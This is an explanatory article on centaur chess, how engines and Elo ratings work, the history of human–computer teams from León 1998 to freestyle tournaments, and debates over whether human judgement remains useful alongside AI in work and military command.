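# Centaur chess and the declining value of human–AI teams in decision-making and military command

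## Chess engines, human–machine teams and how their value is measured

Centaur chess is chess in which a human and one or more chess programs play as one side, with the human making the final choice of move. In 1972, before the term existed, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested in *New Scientist* that the brute calculating power of chess programs made possible a new kind of "consultation chess", in which a player would confer with a machine rather than with other people. Garry Kasparov staged the first such match in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue as reigning world champion. By the mid-2000s human–machine teams were beating both grandmasters and programs, but by the late 2010s their advantage had shrunk to almost nothing.

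People who have never played the game cite these teams as a reason to think that humans will remain useful alongside ever stronger AI. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, applied the idea to the military in 2016, calling it "centaur warfighting". Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how chess programs play and what the teams were better than.

### How an engine chooses a move

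A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. It lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, producing a tree that grows about thirtyfold with each half-move. No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, usually in units of a pawn. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the engine, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Alpha–beta search lets the engine skip branches that cannot change the result, so it can search deeper in the same time.

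A chess engine accounts for events beyond the last position it searches only to the extent that its evaluation of that position anticipates them. Programmers call this limit the horizon. Suppose an engine that looks ten half-moves ahead is certain to lose a trapped bishop. It may give away pawns with pointless threats, because each threat forces a reply and delays the loss until the eleventh or twelfth half-move, which the engine doesn't search. A competent human sees at once that the bishop is lost. The first human–machine teams relied on such differences. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, describes the intended division of labour, in which the engine calculated tactics and checked for errors while the human supplied strategic judgement, candidate moves and longer plans.

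Until 2017 the leading chess engines evaluated positions with formulas that experts had written by hand from familiar chess concepts. In December of that year DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which had learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself and combined this learned judgement with search. It played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a version of the leading open-source engine, winning 28 and drawing 72. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their search but replaced the handwritten formula with a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The network runs fast on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the old one. The new version examined about half as many positions per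 second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Its better judgement of each position, which was what the human partner had been there to provide, more than made up for the slower search.

### Ratings, draws and small differences

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, after the Hungarian-American Arpad Elo, who devised them. A player's rating goes up after scoring more points than expected and down after scoring fewer. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

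E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) stress that this is an expectation of points and not a probability of winning. An expected score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or it could mean 28 wins and 72 draws.

A 100-point Elo advantage gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64 per game. AlphaZero averaged 0.64 per game against Stockfish 8.

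A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91. The Stockfish developers put version 14 at least 400 rating points ahead of version 7, a top engine in 2016. After about five years of development, the older version would therefore be expected to score at most about nine points in a hundred games against the newer one.

A player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/1.01, or 0.99 points per game. The University at Buffalo notes place engines about that far above the best human players, so a world champion could expect about one draw in fifty games. The figure is rough, since engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

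Draws become more common as play improves. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analysed 7.7 million human tournament games and found that 22% were drawn when the players' ratings averaged 1800, and 40% when they averaged 2400. The share is higher still among engines. In 27,000 games posted in Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, the January 2026 version of Stockfish scored 64% against other engines, and 62% of the games were draws.

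Draws don't show which side is stronger, so frequent draws make a modest advantage very hard to detect. Suppose a team is strong enough to win, on average, 60% of its decisive games against a rival. Without draws, about 100 games would be enough to distinguish its advantage from luck with reasonable confidence. If nine in ten games are drawn, it would take about 1,000 games, and the team's overall score would be only 51%, equivalent to an advantage of seven Elo points.

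Engine developers get around the difficulty by playing very large numbers of games. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records one change to Stockfish that needed 434,784 games to pass its test, with 111,417 wins to 110,528 losses, an edge of less than one Elo point. The developers also set their pass marks in "normalized Elo", a rescaled unit that, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, makes the length of a test independent of the share of draws. They count results in pairs of games, with the two engines playing the same opening twice with colours reversed. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points on version 18, which corresponds to a score of only about 56%, but the Stockfish team also reported that it won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

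People cannot play 400,000 games, so a tournament can reveal a large advantage for centaurs over engines but will seldom show whether a small one exists.

### Three kinds of computer-assisted chess

Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which both players use computers. In June 1998, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game, and both used the engine Fritz 5 and the database ChessBase 7.0. They tied 3–3. Because both sides have the same software, the result depends on the players themselves and how well each uses the software. No engine plays on its own, so such a match cannot show whether a human–machine team is stronger than its engine alone.

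Freestyle chess dropped the requirement that players use equal machines. Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007), a report on an online series with a prize fund of $16,000 per tournament, describes how entrants could form teams and use any software and hardware they liked. Promoters have since given the same name to an unrelated variant with shuffled starting positions. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes a tournament that year in which two amateurs beat masters. Since engines could also take part with no human choosing their moves, freestyle results come closest to a direct test of the centaur. The test is still loose, because a winning team may have had a better method or a faster computer.

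Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, so an engine can run overnight on a single position. *Rules and reminders*, a page from the Polish correspondence organisation KSzGK, explains one time limit under which a player starts with 30 days and receives three more with every move, or 150 days over a 40-move game. The game's world federation, the ICCF (2026), requires every event that counts for its ratings to allow computers. Every entrant is a person, but the results don't show whether a player overruled the engine after long study or copied its first choice.

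### Augmentation and synergy

Statements that human–machine teams "work" run together two different comparisons. Ciancarini and Pareschi write them out, with P for performance, H for the human, A for the artificial system and H + A for the two together:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is a team's gain over the human alone, and synergy is its gain over its best member alone, which today is usually the AI. Suppose a club player rated 2000 works with an engine rated 3600, and the pair plays at 3550. Augmentation is 1,550 points, but synergy is minus 50, so the pair could expect to score about 43% against the engine playing alone. Synergy is the relevant measure for deciding whether to keep the human on the team.

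In some settings, researchers can measure only augmentation, the improvement in human performance with AI help. Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, whose performance then improved. Because the experiment measured human learning, a score for the machine alone would be meaningless. Where the human, the machine and the team can each be scored, Ciancarini and Pareschi ask researchers to report all three scores. Augmentation often does not bring a gain over the better partner working alone, and they cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, AI help improved human performance but human–AI combinations did not outperform the better partner.

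Few researchers have measured human–AI synergy in chess, although its exact results and strong machines seem to make it ideal for the purpose. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 core studies of strategic reasoning in chess, published from 2023 to 2026, by the kind of agent each examined and by what it measured. Seven evaluated human–AI synergy. None of the 28 studies of large language models did, although people now use such models as chess tutors and commentators. Seven may be an overcount, because the category also included "complementarity" and, as the two researchers acknowledge, did not separate improved human performance from synergy proper. No second person independently coded the whole set, and the starting date excludes any research from the years when centaurs were winning. The count is good evidence that recent work has neglected synergy, but it does not show whether human–AI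 teams achieve it.

The two researchers argue that the tasks on which a team beats its stronger member change as the machine improves, and they call the limit of this set of tasks a "dynamic complementarity boundary". When the engine is far stronger, a human who intervenes in its choice of moves has few chances to improve it and many to make it worse, though the human may still be useful in choosing and configuring the engines or in setting the goal. The researchers developed this idea after finishing their classification and did not test it on the 84 studies, so it remains a hypothesis.

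### The same comparison in military command

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military courses of action. A planner exploit is a line of action that an opponent chooses because the AI planner handles it badly. For example, a brigade defending a river might use a planner that treats heavy radio traffic as the sign of a main attack. An enemy that has discovered this could have a few trucks drive around in the north with their transmitters on while its assault force assembles in the south in radio silence. The planner would then recommend sending the reserve north.

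Under full deference, the brigade carries out the planner's proposals without independent human judgement, so it sends the reserve. Under hybrid command, officers review the proposals and either choose among them or override them, which means rejecting the machine's recommendation and doing something else. An officer may ask why nobody has seen any bridging equipment in the north. The officer may also have that doubt but let the order stand because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. On a day with no deception, the officer may override a sound proposal.

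A brigade that fights better with an AI planner than without it has demonstrated augmentation. Synergy would require hybrid command to do better than full deference to the planner, and people draw different lessons from chess about whether it can. Some hold that a well-run team stays ahead of any machine, so commanders should learn to run one well. Others expect the human to become a liability soon after the machine pulls ahead. A third view is that commanders should stay as a check on AI planners even if they add no strength, because an opponent will look for exploits. Which view is right depends on when human help stopped winning games of chess, whether a weaker partner can improve a much stronger one, whether people notice when an opponent is exploiting their planner, and whether war leaves more room for human judgement than chess does.

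## The case that a human with a good method improves any machine

People who expect human–machine teams to stay ahead argue that an engine repeatedly misjudges the same kinds of position. Someone who has learned to recognize those positions, even if not a strong player, can overrule the engine there and accept its moves everywhere else. On this argument, a better engine improves the team too, and the team will beat the engine playing alone as long as every engine has habitual faults and someone studies them.

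Garry Kasparov did more than anyone to spread this view. He based it on the advanced chess match he played in León in 1998 and an online freestyle tournament in 2005.

### León, 1998

In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov recalled that the idea came from seeing that computers are good at what people are bad at, and the reverse. He wondered what would happen if the two played as partners. In León he found having an engine beside him as disturbing as it was exciting. It could show him the consequences of any move he was considering, so he stopped worrying about tactical blunders and concentrated on plans. He had little time to consult it, though, and thought the games far from perfect.

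Topalov won the first game. The Independent's *Chess* (1998), a column written during the match, put Kasparov ahead 2½–1½ after four games, but he scored only half a point in the last two and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without engines. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match rules fit that explanation, since the players agreed to consult databases of past games only in games three and four, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. In the other four games, they had help only from engines.

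Kasparov did win the earlier match 4–0, but the score overstated his superiority. The Week in Chess (1998) carried a full report of the match, played in Sofia on 2 and 3 May with 25 minutes per player per game. In the third game Topalov reached a winning position with about forty seconds left, then overlooked a mate in two. Kasparov told reporters that 3–1 would have been the logical result. He was rated 2825 and Topalov 2740, and an 85-point lead gives an expected score of 0.62 per game, or about 2.5 points from four games and 3.7 from six. Kasparov therefore scored 1.5 points more than expected in Sofia and 0.7 less in León. A shortfall of 0.7 over six games could easily be chance, and the players in León also had more than twice as long to think. His explanation may still be correct, since an engine on each side should cancel some of the stronger player's advantage, but these two matches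 are weak evidence for it.

Not all contemporaries were impressed. Polhill (1998), in *CHESS*, called the match "utterly futile" and enjoyed only the five-minute play-off, which was played without computers. There the players repeated the first 21 moves of game one, which Topalov had won with an engine's help, but this time Kasparov won.

The later matches in León don't settle whether engines narrow the gap between players. Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 there in 1999, and the correspondent of The Independent's *Chess* had never seen anybody else operate the ChessBase software nearly as fast as Anand. That suggests handling the computer was a separate skill. But Crowther (1999), in *THE WEEK IN CHESS 240*, found the result unsurprising, so Anand was probably the favourite with or without a computer. Three years later Vladimir Kramnik took the event with one win and draws in all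 his other games, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik on Advanced Chess and Fritz* (2002).

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In May and June 2005, a tournament on the Playchess server put assisted players and unaided engines in the same field, which had not happened at León. The German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* helped to organise it, and the PAL group of Abu Dhabi, which was developing the chess supercomputer Hydra, sponsored it. After a qualifier with 48 entrants, 43 teams and machines played eight rounds at 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. The best eight went on to knock-out matches of four games each.

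ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the standings after the eight rounds, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes several entries.

| Entry | Who or what played | Score in the eight rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three ordinary computers | 6½ | Won the tournament |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, a colleague and engines | 5½ | Lost the final |
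| Tank1 | Grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev with an engine | 5½ | Third |
| Dieb Fritz | Four-processor server, no human | 5 | Lost in the quarter-finals |
| Ares01 | Hydra with 32 processors and some human intervention | 4 | Eliminated |
| Zor_Champ | Hydra with 16 processors, no human | 3½ | Eliminated |

Kasparov wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The standings support him, but he left out that one of the two Hydras was itself a human–machine team. That team finished half a point ahead of the unaided Hydra, and its operators blamed its poor result on a new version of the program, which they had installed two days before the start and not fully tested. Its failure therefore counts against a human–machine team as much as against a supercomputer.

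Dieb Fritz, the unaided machine that reached the quarter-finals, lost there to Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. One of those games shows what the human added. On move 17 the machine pushed a pawn that left two of its own pawns stuck on dark squares, where they blocked its dark-squared bishop. It lost thirty moves later, in an ending where the bishop was nearly useless. Dieter Steinwender, who annotated the game for ChessBase, suggested that if Black had foreseen this ending at move 17, only a human could have been responsible. No engine of the time could have searched that far ahead.

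On 15 June, with four entrants left, ChessBase made an early assessment that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists had been titled players using computers. Outsiders did not yet know who ZackS was and assumed that the team included at least one grandmaster. One rumour named Kasparov. Four days later ZackS won the final 2½–1½ against Dobrov's team, which included a second player, rated above 2600. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton, who coached soccer and snowboarding at a New Hampshire school, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator. Their ratings were about 1685 and 1390 respectively.

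### How the winners chose their moves

*PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005) gives Cramton and Stephen's own account of how they played. They used three modest computers, one of them belonging to Cramton's father. They usually ran a different engine on each, with Shredder 8 on a 2.8 GHz Pentium, Fritz 8 or Junior 7 on an AMD machine, and Junior 7 on an old 1.6 GHz Pentium. They relied mainly on Shredder and Fritz. Once only a few pieces remained, they could look up the exact result in tables of solved endings.

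The pair did most of their work before the games. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. They chose openings they knew and liked, and checked them against databases of past games. Before the third game of the final, they had failed to find an advantage against Dobrov's defence, so they switched to a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move seven they avoided their usual move, which was less common and might have made Dobrov stop and think, and played the one most likely to bring his routine reply. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game. According to the opening books, Black's position was satisfactory up to that point. By then ZackS had two minutes more on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

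Once they were out of their preparation, they worked in a fixed order. They listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, taken from their experience of similar positions or from the engines' shared recommendations. Each then explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared Shredder's and Fritz's evaluations.

They describe a preference for plans they understood, but no fixed rule for cases where the engines disagreed with each other or with them. On move 23 of the same game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, so that their opponent would have to put his own queen on a worse square to advance his centre pawns, which was his only sensible plan. A few moves later they opened the queenside, although Fritz rated Black slightly better. They admitted that the idea was not clear to them at the time.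 By move 34 almost any engine showed that White was winning by force.

They said their main strengths included knowing how each engine judged particular kinds of position and seeing past the engines' search horizon. They were weak in very complicated positions, which they could not work through in the time available. In the quarter-final against the German international master Jörg Blauert, they nearly lost one game that way. In the next game, they had a chance to win but argued about how to take it and missed it.

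### Kasparov's formula

Kasparov concluded from the 2005 tournament that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The tournament supports one of these comparisons better than the other.

There is little evidence that ZackS was better than a strong computer alone. All three of its opponents in the knock-out rounds were titled players with engines, so the evidence is that it finished above a few unaided machines in the standings. One of those, Zor_Champ, had a reputation going back nearly a year but only eight games to support it. The hardware comparison does support Kasparov's case. Hydra had far more computing power than ZackS's three household PCs, so greater computing power does not explain ZackS's result.

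The comparison with strong humans has better support. Including the qualifier, ZackS scored 12½ out of 15 before the knock-out rounds, an advantage of about 280 Elo points over its average opponent, which luck doesn't explain. The final was much closer, with one win and three draws. If Dobrov had drawn the third game, the match would have gone to a faster tie-break. A grandmaster's victory there would have confirmed what ChessBase had concluded four days earlier, and the formula would probably not exist.

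The word "process" is the weakest part of the formula. Most of the other qualifiers declined to say how they worked, so nobody compared their methods with ZackS's. The grandmasters' process is called inferior only because they lost. Testing the formula would require the same players to use different methods, or different players to use the same method, and the tournament wasn't designed to do either.

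"Weak human" is also misleading. Cramton and Stephen were weak at unaided chess, about a thousand rating points below some of their opponents, but they were not weak at using engines, which they had practised over 10,000 engine games. (Later research on centaur players found that the two skills do differ.) The 2005 result is better summarized as showing that, when both sides had engines, skill in using them could outweigh a very large difference in chess skill. This comparison between teams suggests that a well-run team could also beat its own engine, but the tournament did not measure that.

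### What a skilled centaur does during a game

Dagh Nielsen, a thirty-year-old Danish mathematician, won the fifth event in the same series in March 2007. His rating was 2163, which is good for a club player but far below grandmaster level. He was the only human on his team. He won four games in the final and drew five, and afterwards he annotated several of his games move by move, explaining his reasons.

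Nielsen ran two copies of one engine, Rybka. The faster computer searched for the single best line, so that he would quickly see any deep resource. The slower one showed the best two, three or four moves. If the second-best move was nearly as good as the best, he had a real choice to make. If it was much worse, the position was forced and he could save his time. He thought using two or three different engines, as ZackS had done, was less valuable than knowing one engine very well, including the types of position it got wrong. The two best-documented winners therefore disagreed about a basic point of method, so "better process" does not refer to any one procedure.

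He spent most of his thinking time early. He observed that large swings were rare between well-equipped teams, and that by the middle of the game usually only two of the three possible results were still realistic. He thought it worth a good deal of time to make sure those two were a win and a draw. In one preliminary game he spent fifteen minutes on his eleventh move.

When Rybka showed a draw, Nielsen asked whether the position was of a kind that it misjudged. In the first round of the preliminaries, one of his games seemed headed for a draw by endless checks. Nielsen had two pawns against one on the queenside, and he knew that engines of the time had trouble judging king-and-pawn endings far in advance. He took that as a warning and searched by hand until he found a surprising rook check, several moves ahead, that would lead to a winning pawn ending. None of the engines he later tried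 recognized the move's strength within a reasonable time. He still needed his opponent to choose the wrong way to force the draw, and his opponent did.

In his preparation he also looked for moves that no engine would suggest. He played one in the first round of the final, giving up a rook for a bishop in a position he had analysed at home and hoped to reach in that game. The opposing team wondered whether he had slipped with the mouse. They spent 20 minutes on one of the next few moves, which left them about 25, while he still had an hour. With deeper analysis, their apparent advantage of half a pawn shrank to nothing and sometimes became a disadvantage. They resigned on move 37.

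Nielsen also exploited his opponents' trust in their engines. Rybka was known to overrate advances of the rook's pawn against a castled king, and ZackS made such an advance against him in the eighth round. Nielsen had already examined the move and judged it harmless, and he suspected that Rybka's favourable score had misled his opponent. Later in the game he spent no time on one difficult defence, because Rybka scored it poorly and ZackS was therefore unlikely to choose it. This is the chess equivalent of exploiting a known flaw in an opponent's planning software, and it worked against a human–machine team that had won the event two years earlier.

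In that game's ending he spent twelve minutes on one move and worked out a win as far as move 59. He then played the moves almost instantly, so that ZackS, short of time, had no chance to find a saving trick. He was proud of the analysis but did not know whether an unaided engine would have played the position any worse.

That doubt is fair. Nielsen had qualified on below-average hardware, but for the final he borrowed the best computer that Rybka's programmer had, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the result. His notes are good evidence that he corrected particular errors by one engine. They also show that this depended on the engine's faults being stable, familiar and large enough to decide a game. Rybka still relied on a handwritten formula, and the argument that a good method improves *any* machine holds only if engines continue to have faults that a person can recognise.

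### From chess to work

In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model of the labour market. He expected people's earnings to depend more and more on whether their skills complemented intelligent machines or competed with them, and freestyle teams were his example of complementing them. He argued that human–computer teams were the best teams and that the person running the machine didn't have to be an expert in the task. This version of Kasparov's formula was encouraging for workers because it implied that there would be a place for people who were good with software, even if they were not especially good at the job the software did.

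Cowen attached a condition. Below some critical level of skill, adding a person makes the team less effective than the machine alone, so it becomes more important than before for people to know their own limits. This weakens the optimistic reading, because nothing keeps the critical level fixed. If it rises as machines improve, fewer and fewer people will reach it, and eventually there may be nobody who does.

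*The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, applied the story more freely, concluding that people working alongside machines could improve any number of results. It also misdated the amateurs' victory to the 1990s, and Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book of that year, put it in 1995. The date matters because the two amateurs won in 2005, and what they proved applies only to the engines of that year.

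Kasparov, the best-known advocate of the view that a good method keeps the human useful, had become more cautious by then. Collins reports that *Deep Thinking* repeats the formula but accepts that algorithms will improve and hardware will get faster until the human partner adds nothing. Kasparov describes the years in which people and machines could compete at chess as a tiny dot on the historical timeline, and the period of useful partnership as only a little longer.

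Kasparov had not given up the idea outside chess. In the same book he treats chess as too simple to be the best test of machine intelligence, because its board is small enough for brute calculation to master. A defender of the human–machine team can argue from this that people will keep their value longer where the problem is larger and partly hidden. But Kasparov had already warned in his 2010 essay that programs were doing better and better against strong poker players, even though hidden cards, bluffing and variable stakes might seem to make poker safe from computers.

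## The case that the human soon becomes a liability

By 2017 Kasparov accepted that the human partner would one day add nothing in chess. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought this should have been obvious from the start. In December 2018 a Reddit user recalled getting the idea from Tyler Cowen that people working with machines were the future of work. Gwern replied that Cowen and others had been very irresponsible to encourage such complacency, in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*.

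### A decade in chess, a year in Go

Gwern argued that engines were bound to keep improving, so the human would soon become a net liability. By this reckoning, the centaur period in chess lasted barely a decade and would have been shorter if researchers had not abandoned computer chess after Deep Blue's victory.

Gwern thought human–AI teams in Go could have outperformed AI alone for a year at best. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, but lost one game after badly misjudging a position. A champion working with the program might have caught that error. By May 2017, when a later version called Master beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, Gwern thought humans were too far behind to help. AlphaGo Zero surpassed Master within months.

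Both figures are estimates based on playing strength. Gwern cited no match in which a person and a Go program together faced the program alone, and organisers had stopped holding centaur chess tournaments well before 2018. The title avturchin gave the post also goes further than Gwern's comment. It rules out *any* useful combination of person and machine lasting more than ten years, while Gwern wrote about two games and called them uncomfortable precedents.

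Another LessWrong user objected that people cannot generalise so easily to everything humans do from games with limited options and full information, where both players see the whole position. About three years later Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have written books generalising from such games, as they had done while they liked the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is a poor guide to other work, neither the rise nor the fall of centaurs justifies a prediction about human–AI teams elsewhere. Anyone who predicts that humans will become a liability in other work needs to explain why they became one in chess, so that others can check whether the same causes operate outside games.

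### How a partner becomes a liability

A person improves an engine's play mainly by overriding it when it is wrong. In 2007 Dagh Nielsen could do this because Rybka misjudged king-and-pawn endings. Once an engine plays those endings correctly, he must look for subtler faults, which fewer people can find. Each improvement in the engine therefore makes useful corrections rarer.

Human judgement improves slowly, so as engines get stronger, a player who overrides the engine on a hunch is about as likely to be wrong as before, and the mistake does more harm because the rejected move was better. The player's thinking also uses up time on the clock. Nielsen once spent fifteen minutes on his eleventh move, and the less he has to contribute, the less he gains from those minutes.

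A chess player who can't tell when their own move is better than the engine's can either override it by feel, which makes the team weaker than the engine, or never override it, which makes the player redundant. In the discussion under *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and a co-author, one participant argued that a team should never be weaker than its engine, because the player can always accept the engine's move. Another thought this true only in an idealised case. If the human's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, the team gains from the other 0.1% only if someone can tell which cases those are, and that may be hard to do reliably.

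Even a human who strengthens the team may not be worth the cost. A participant in the same thread guessed that spending a million dollars on computing power would do more for a centaur than its top human player did. This is a harder standard than synergy, because the team must beat an engine running on whatever extra hardware the human's pay would buy. In 2005, human players more than made up for weaker hardware when ZackS, using three household computers, finished above the 16-processor Hydra.

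Nobody in the thread tested the guess. It may be hard to test in chess, because engines draw most of their games against one another, so a million dollars of hardware adds very few points. Another participant asked for clear evidence that humans had become negligible in chess, and thought people were too confident about it.

### Three periods in each field

Kulveit and the co-author expect different fields to make the transition to AI at different times. In each field, people are at first clearly better than AI. In the "cyborg period" that follows, people and AI have different strengths, and a team beats either alone. In the last period, AI does as well as any team, and the human contribution ranges from negligible to negative. A commenter suggested telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project.

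| Period | Strongest performer | Best use of $1,000 | Examples the post gave in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | People | All on human labour | Research on making AI safe, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Mixed | Teams | Some on each | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI-only | AI, with teams at best equal | All on AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

In the mixed period, neither share would fall to zero even if the price of people or machines changed tenfold. In the AI-only period, moving a single dollar to human labour makes the result worse, because it takes capacity away from the machine or adds noise to its decisions. This is a fairly exact meaning of "liability", though the commenter admitted that the definition was not well formalised. The commenter also did not know which period would include a person telling a well-behaved AI what people want, a contribution that stays valuable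 however capable the AI becomes. In military command, deciding what a campaign is meant to achieve could therefore remain a human task after AI had taken over choosing where to send the reserve.

The post says that some fields may never reach the last period and that others may skip the mixed one. It lists military strategy and nuclear command among the fields where the change could matter a great deal. It also recommends that people practise working with AI now, because the mixed period, however short, will probably be when they have the most influence over what follows.

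Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the chess precedent to programming in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that machines had overtaken the human–machine teams that won at chess fifteen to twenty years earlier, and that the same would happen in software. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes him at greater length, including his view that demand for engineers may even rise during this phase, though it "may be very brief". Amodei is well placed to know how good such systems are, but his company also earns money by selling them. Programming was already in this phase when Kulveit's post appeared, so it had lasted about three years by the time Amodei spoke.

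### Soldiers under machine direction

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many military human–AI teams, the AI will make the decisions and people will carry them out. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, they compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, rather than the human-headed centaur. They are responding to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who argued that in most cases teams led by humans would outfight both people and machines operating separately.

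Sparrow and Henschke's main reason is that AI is advancing faster at thinking than robots are at moving and handling things. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship and directs workers to the shelves, and the workers do the lifting. On land, machines can already combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to pick out targets faster than any staff, but they cannot yet clear a building, dig in a gun or cross mud and rubble reliably. At sea, software can choose a ship's route and rank its targets, while sailors still load the weapons and repair the engines. Sparrow and Henschke think military planners have overlooked this pattern because most successful unmanned systems fly, and the air has few obstacles.

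They also describe how an AI's advice turns into orders. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and in 2022 it asked companies for AI that could detect targets, help plan missions and act as a battlefield assistant. Soldiers will tend to trust such a system because of automation bias. It will also use sensor data that they can't see, so ignoring it may be a mistake. Past a certain level of performance, a soldier who overrides the AI endangers everyone nearby, so its advice is in effect an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this has already happened with some automatic guns that defend ships and bases against missiles and shells. Operators may have to approve each engagement, but they aren't in charge if they almost never refuse.

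The argument mixes the claim that soldiers will defer to machines with the claim that they should. Automation bias explains why they will, even when the machine is wrong, but only the machine's superior performance could justify deferring to it. The article assumes that superiority for the future more than it demonstrates it. Its most ambitious prediction, an AI in the role of a general, calls for the same caution. Sparrow and Henschke say this is not yet feasible. AI does well at wargames because it can play them over and over, but existing simulations represent weapons, terrain and populations too poorly for that skill to carry over to war. If simulations become accurate enough, Sparrow and Henschke expect the side with the better AI to win.

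They don't welcome all of this. They take seriously the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die, though they note that human officers also use soldiers as means to an end. They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn, since an AI could direct a squad under the command of human officers, and civilian leaders could still set the aims of a war run by an AI general.

### When decisions outrun people

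In chess, a weaker human partner makes worse choices than the engine, but in a fast war even a human who makes better choices than the machine could be a liability by making them too late.

John Allen, a retired Marine general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, use the term "hyperwar" for conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American Security Project quotes this definition, which dates from 2017. In Fifth Domain's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said AI would shorten the cycle until keeping humans in it became almost impossible in most places. Commanders would supply the intent and machines would do much of the fighting.

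*AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, their 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, extends the argument from weapons to headquarters. They expected about half of the extra speed to come from faster intelligence analysis and the rest from AI support for command decisions. This matters for AI planners because it puts staff officers under the same pressure as gunners. Allen sat on the board of Husain's company, so both had a commercial interest in the prediction, and they gave no measurements of how long real staffs take or how much a faster decision is worth. Husain also left people a larger role than the definition does. He expected them to keep the decision to start a war and, for the foreseeable future, to control when to fire in low-intensity conflicts.

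Some Chinese officers drew a similar conclusion from Go. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, describes how AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol prompted high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Some PLA writers predicted a battlefield "singularity," after which the human mind could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then supervise the machines without taking part in each decision. The objection about full-information games applies to these officers as much as to Cowen, because a general, unlike a Go player, cannot see all the forces in play.

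Kania judged that in some contexts a human who must approve each action will inevitably become a liability. But she found no consensus on this in the PLA. Its senior commanders distrust subordinates and like to control units directly. That could make AI attractive to them, but it could also make them reluctant to hand over any authority, especially since the army answers to the Communist Party and an AI might not follow the Party line. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots that had criticised the Party.

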